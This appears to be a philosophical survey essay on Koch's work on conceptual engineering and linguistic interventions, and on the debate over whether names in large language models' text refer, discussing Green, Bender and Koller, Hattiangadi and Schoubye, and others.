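In Koch and Ohlhorst's terms, light conceptual engineering puts a new label on a concept people already use. Chalmers says his phrase "the hard problem of consciousness" caught on because everyone already knew what the problem was. Moderate conceptual engineering combines familiar concepts into one that is hard to use without practice, such as Haslanger's concept of a woman. Heavy-duty conceptual engineering introduces a "foreign" concept, which nobody in the community has or could build from the concepts they do have. This increases the community's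 semantic expressive power, which is everything an ideally rational thinker could build from its concepts.

Nobody can introduce a foreign concept by defining it, because the definition would have to use concepts that people already have. Koch and Ohlhorst propose a process called bootstrapping instead, and illustrate it with the psychologist Susan Carey's account of how children learn to count. In their simplified version, a toddler can keep track of up to three objects but has no concept of a number. She learns to recite the words "one" to "ten" in order, without attaching any meaning to them. Next she points to a different object as she says each word, and gradually connects "one", "two" and "three" with the small groups she can already recognise. Then she notices that each new word goes with one more object, and infers that "four" must mean three and one more. The words began as placeholders,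 and by giving them meanings she has acquired concepts that she couldn't have defined.

Unlike a child, who has adults to guide her, a researcher with a new concept has no guide, and the example here is Johannes Kepler. Astronomers believed that crystalline spheres carried the planets until they observed comets passing through the places where the spheres should have been. Kepler first supposed that each planet had a soul that moved it. But planets further from the Sun move more slowly, so he gave a soul to the Sun alone, with a power that weakened over distance. Light also weakens with distance and is physical, so Kepler reinterpreted the Sun's soul, by analogy, as a physical force acting across empty space. On this account, the soul was a placeholder for a concept that nobody had yet.

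The most serious objection is that the concept may not have been foreign. A standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, defines a new theoretical term by its role in a theory. If *T*(*f*) is a theory about a force *f*, we can replace the name of the force with a variable and say "there is an *x* such that *T*(*x*)". For Kepler, this might be "there is something that comes from the Sun, moves the planets and weakens with distance". People had all the concepts in that sentence before Kepler. If the sentence captures his new concept, he was doing moderate conceptual engineering.

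Koch and Ohlhorst reply that such definitions aren't always available and that even an ideally rational person couldn't find this one without first having the theory. This explains why Kepler needed something like bootstrapping, but it doesn't show that his thought had been unthinkable. They define expressive power by what an ideal thinker could build from her concepts, and she could build the sentence about the Sun without knowing whether it was true. Their claim is safest for concepts that no such sentence can define, and they don't show that Kepler's concept was one of them.

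They admit that many examples of conceptual engineering in philosophy aren't heavy-duty, since philosophers usually present their new concepts as definitions. They partly agree with Matti Eklund, who thinks conceptual engineering affects "which concepts we more easily or readily employ" and not which ones we have.

### The DFG project and the Heidelberg talk

Koch's current project addresses these questions more generally. According to DFG's *The Philosophy of Linguistic Interventions (POLI)*, people who try to change language often assume that they are enabling others to think new thoughts, but the effects have not been explored enough. The project draws on research into nameability, word learning, how differences between languages affect thought, and the inferences people draw from stereotypes. Koch wants to use this research to predict what an intervention will do and to write guidelines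 for people planning one. The project's grant also funded his reply to Ritchie.

Koch has since come to doubt the common view that linguistic interventions expand or contract the range of thoughts open to people. In the abstract for *Do linguistic interventions change minds?*, a talk at Heidelberg University on 12 January 2026, he proposes instead that interventions make categories more or less salient, and so change how likely people are to use those categories (Koch, 2026). On this view, doctors could always think about mothers who became depressed after giving birth, and the term "postpartum depression" made them more likely to do so.

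This fits the argument from nameability well, but it is harder to reconcile with heavy-duty conceptual engineering. Koch could say that people need bootstrapping as well as a new word to acquire a foreign concept. But bootstrapping can begin with new words, as it does when a child learns to count. He would then have to explain why teaching a community in this way isn't a linguistic intervention, or treat it as an exception. For ordinary interventions, at least, his view is now close to Eklund's.

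## Do the names in an LLM's text refer to anything?

The DFG grant for Koch's project on linguistic interventions also supported *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, his 2025 article on LLMs. The article reuses parts of his earlier work, including Nimtz's idea of a paradigm term and a distinction between kinds of intention from Koch's paper with Wiegmann, though it isn't about conceptual engineering. Mitchell Green, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, criticised the article in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), and Koch answered him in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025). Koch doesn't seem to have published anything on AI since, and neither of his two articles discusses AI risk or governance.

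### The octopus

Koch's main target is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people talk through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus listens in. It learns to predict their replies so well that it could impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller argue that it still wouldn't know what "coconut" means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts. They think a system that learns only from text is in the same position.

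Koch replies that this is too demanding. Martha, who has heard one false thing about Obama, couldn't pick him out of a crowd, but she can still talk about him. Bender and Koller also don't separate meaning from reference. Someone could agree with them that the octopus doesn't understand "coconut" and still think the word refers to coconuts when the octopus uses it.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, had already given an externalist answer of this kind. They imagine that Luke texts "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that ants happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the same sentence. Luke's message is false (Gödel proved the result), but it is about Peano, because Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. The ants' tracks aren't about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think an LLM may be more like Luke, since the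 words it learns from have a history too. But they don't claim to have a decisive argument, and they leave open whether an LLM would need intentions to refer, which is the question Koch tries to settle.

Koch limits his claim to semantic reference, meaning whether "Obama" in an LLM's text stands for Obama, and leaves aside whether the LLM means anyone by it. He also assumes that LLMs have no mental states, and so no beliefs or intentions. He says there is broad agreement about this, which may be too strong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes an intense debate about whether LLMs have human-like cognitive capacities. But the assumption only makes his task harder, because it should be easier for LLMs' words to refer if LLMs do have intentions.

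### Koch's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The names in the texts that an LLM learns from refer to people and things.
2. Borrowing a name takes something that keeps the borrower's use of it continuous with earlier uses.
3. After that, the name keeps its reference unless the borrower forms an intention to use it differently.
4. In people, an intention secures this continuity. In an LLM, the design of the system does.

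It follows that the names in an LLM's text refer to the same things as when we use them. None of the critics below disputes the first premise.

The second and third premises come from Koch's reading of Kripke's condition that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as earlier speakers did. Koch thinks it's reasonable to require a speaker who first learns a name to intend to refer to whoever the other speakers refer to. The speaker doesn't need to have a particular person in mind, since Martha has nobody in mind when she first hears of Obama. Requiring the intention every time the speaker uses the name would be too much, because people mostly use names automatically.

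Jens Kipper and Zeynep Soysal object that if only the first intention matters, a speaker could never give the name a new reference. Koch answers that she can do so at any time by forming a contrary intention. He denies only that she has to keep renewing the original one.

An LLM easily meets the third premise's condition, because something with no intentions has no contrary ones. It is harder to show that an LLM can borrow a name in the first place.

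### Can anything replace the intention?

Mallory, who thinks that treating a chatbot's output as meaningful is a useful fiction, says that a chatbot's names can't refer in the way Kripke describes. There may be a causal chain from the training text to the chatbot's words, but the chatbot doesn't intentionally repeat anything. Koch replies that Kripke required an intention in order to exclude cases where someone has stopped using a name as others do, such as the man who calls his aardvark "Napoleon". If something else can ensure that an LLM goes on using a name as others do, the intention isn't needed.

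Green questions the third premise. Most of the intentions people act on are implicit, like the intention to keep walking, and he thinks a speaker needs at least an implicit intention whenever she uses a name. If she had been talking about "Obama" and then told us that she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had referred to Obama, even though she had no contrary intention. Green clearly disagrees with Koch about later uses of a name, though Koch writes in his reply that Green doesn't seem to. Koch could still answer that if design can replace the intention when an LLM first acquires a name, it is hard to see why it couldn't also do so later.

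Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a more general argument that reference requires intentions. They disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen and other defenders of LLMs, such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. They don't mention Koch, but their argument would also refute his view if it succeeds. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, as everyone else can see. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have determined which kind of bat her word referred to. Since an LLM has no such intention, they conclude that nothing determines what "bat" refers to in its text. They think the same is true of every word, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages.

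Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one exception. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and what her report means depends on that speaker's intention. They think such cases are rare among people, but Koch could say that they are normal for an LLM.

But Sita is repeating one person, whereas an LLM has learned from many people who used "bat" in both senses. The surrounding words usually determine which sense applies. When an LLM writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, it is using "bat" as people do when they write about the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an LLM represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, in both senses. This is true of the vector the LLM starts with, but it then adjusts that vector to the surrounding words.

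Green says much the same about "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate Onassis. In a sentence about the four causes, it refers to the philosopher, but where the context doesn't help, there may be no fact about which man it refers to. He points out that people, too, are sometimes ambiguous without knowing it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts Koch's argument but thinks it is incomplete for a related reason. A chain of borrowing may connect a name to its bearer, but it doesn't explain how an LLM selects what is relevant in a particular context from everything associated with the name.

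### Does training preserve reference?

The fourth premise depends on how developers make LLMs. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Then they train it to follow instructions, since otherwise it might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Finally, they adjust it using people's feedback on its answers. Koch thinks the borrowing happens in the first stage, because developers build LLMs to apply words "in just the same way" as in the texts.

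Green doubts this. LLMs build vectors from statistics about which words occur together, and people don't seem to learn language like that. People also do things with words that LLMs can't, such as looking at a beach ball and calling it red, or perhaps apologising. Koch replies that he meant that developers design LLMs to continue the ways names are used in the training text, whatever the mechanism. He wasn't comparing how people and LLMs process language. And a person who was unable to apologise could still refer to Obama. This reply seems right, though the phrase "in just the same way" was misleading.

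Samuel Wheeler, an emeritus professor at Green's university, has a more basic objection. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that training extracts only the probabilities of word sequences from the texts. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it doesn't matter what Kant or A. J. Ayer meant. So an LLM doesn't join the chain of people who pass on a name. Wheeler still thinks the names in its answers refer, because its designers intended it to give true answers. He compares it to a thermostat, which can display a truth about the temperature without having any intentions.

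Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's description of itself, which he takes to contradict Koch. But his appendix also includes ChatGPT's statement that its words "inherit their referential networks from human sources", which is close to Koch's view. According to another answer, the chatbot's descriptions of itself come from published documents rather than introspection, so those documents would have been better evidence.

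His objection doesn't depend on this evidence, because everyone agrees that LLMs learn from patterns in text. The question is whether a process that ignores meaning can pass on reference. A photocopier ignores meaning, yet the names in a photocopied book still refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this and reply that a photocopier, unlike an LLM, preserves the text. But Martha also puts "Obama" into new sentences, and the name still refers to him.

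Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. They think an LLM trained on its texts could turn out exactly like one trained on ours. An externalist can accept this, because the same is true of people. Someone on Twin Earth could be internally just like one of us, yet her word "water" would refer to XYZ.

One of Koch's own footnotes creates more difficulty for the fourth premise. In it, he concedes that developers could train an AI system to depart from human usage, but says that they don't and that the first stage of training guarantees the continuity he needs. "Guarantees" is too strong, because developers keep training the model afterwards and could change how it uses a name.

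A user can also do this within a conversation. If she tells a chatbot that Napoleon is her pet aardvark and asks what he should eat, "Napoleon" in the answer will refer to the aardvark. Koch can explain this, because he allows that a chatbot may borrow a name from a user's message. But then the training text doesn't always settle what a name refers to, so his premise is safer as a claim about what LLMs normally do than about what their design guarantees.

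### Other theories and other words

Koch argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on Kripke's version of the causal theory. In Evans's version, a name's reference depends on the source of the information associated with it. Evans was thinking of beliefs and similar states, but Koch suggests that an LLM's data about which words occur near the name could play the same role. A name in the LLM's text would then refer to the dominant source of the information that the writers of the training texts associated with that name. Koch thinks Devitt's theory can be adapted similarly.

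Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject a similar proposal by Cappelen and Dever. Millions of people are named "Muhammad". If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what an LLM has stored about that name, the LLM would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. To avoid this, Koch would have to apply Evans's theory to the name as the LLM uses it in a particular context. He calls his version a rough sketch, so he could add this.

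Most words aren't names, but Koch argues that if an LLM can borrow "Obama", it can also borrow paradigm terms such as "gold" and "water". Kripke thought that people could introduce a word like "gold" much as they name a baby, by pointing to some samples and using the word for whatever substance they are, and that other people then borrow it. Nimtz generalises this to all paradigm terms, which apply to whatever stands in the right relation to the samples. For "water", that relation is being the same liquid. The samples don't have to belong to a natural kind, so Koch also includes "money", "woman" and "point guard".

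In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) raises a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen, who suggest that "water" refers to H2O because H2O is part of the word's history. Wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen, but "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Koch has a better answer than they do, because on Nimtz's account the word applies to the same *liquid* as the samples, and the liquid in a lake is water, not oxygen. The people who introduced the word settled this, and the LLM only has to borrow the word's reference from them. But Ostertag also thinks that on Kripke's picture every link in the chain requires an intention, so he would probably reject Koch's fourth premise.

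Green objects that Koch's argument doesn't cover words like "all" and "not", which nobody could have introduced by naming something. He thinks a simpler argument, based on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, covers every word. On Green's account, someone performs a phatic act if she utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. He can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", knowing that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, without knowing that the sentence means "the dog barks". His words still have their usual meanings. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same letters, there would be no words there. LLMs are good at grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings too.

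Koch has two replies. The first is that Austin required a speaker to utter words *as* belonging to a language, which takes an intention. A competent English speaker whose cough sounds just like "go" hasn't said "go". So if LLMs have no intentions, they can't perform phatic acts. The second is a counterexample. Koch makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka", and supposes that somebody he has never heard of happens to have it. He is good at English grammar, but he hasn't referred to that person. LLMs actually do make up names, such as when they invent authors for books that don't exist. On Koch's view, an invented name refers to nobody, even if someone has that name.

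Green could answer that a made-up name isn't a word of any language, and that his account only covers real words. But then he would have to explain why "Obama" in an LLM's text is a real word and "Buguhajorishka" is not. The obvious explanation is that the LLM got "Obama" from people who were already using it, and this is Koch's view.

Still, Koch doesn't explain in his reply how "all" and "not" get their meanings. Some philosophers hold that the meaning of a logical word is given by the rules for reasoning with it. For example, you can infer "A and B" from the two sentences A and B, and you can infer each of those sentences from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic circuit can have the same structure, so an LLM's "and" means *and* only if the sentences it joins already have content. Koch has a good basis for saying that they do, since he has argued that many of the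 words in those sentences refer.

### Models that take images

Koch and Green both write as if LLMs had no perception, an assumption that was already becoming outdated. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, discuss multimodal systems, which handle other kinds of data as well as text, and the leading models now accept images. Such a model can describe a beach ball in a photograph as red, so Green's example no longer separates LLMs from people as clearly. The octopus is also a worse comparison for a model that has processed many photographs of coconuts.

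Koch's argument doesn't depend on any of this, because he doesn't think that referring to something requires perceiving it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend a different account in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They require that a model's internal states carry information about the world and have the function of doing so, but according to Rhee they also deny that direct contact with the world is necessary.

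Images could matter more when an LLM introduces a new name. Koch says that LLMs can't introduce a name by pointing at something, though they could perhaps do so by describing it. A model that receives a photograph of an unnamed beetle and suggests a name for it comes closer to pointing. But if naming the beetle requires an intention, Koch's argument doesn't explain how an LLM could do it, because on his account the LLM's design can replace an intention only when the model continues an earlier use of a name, and a new name has no earlier use.
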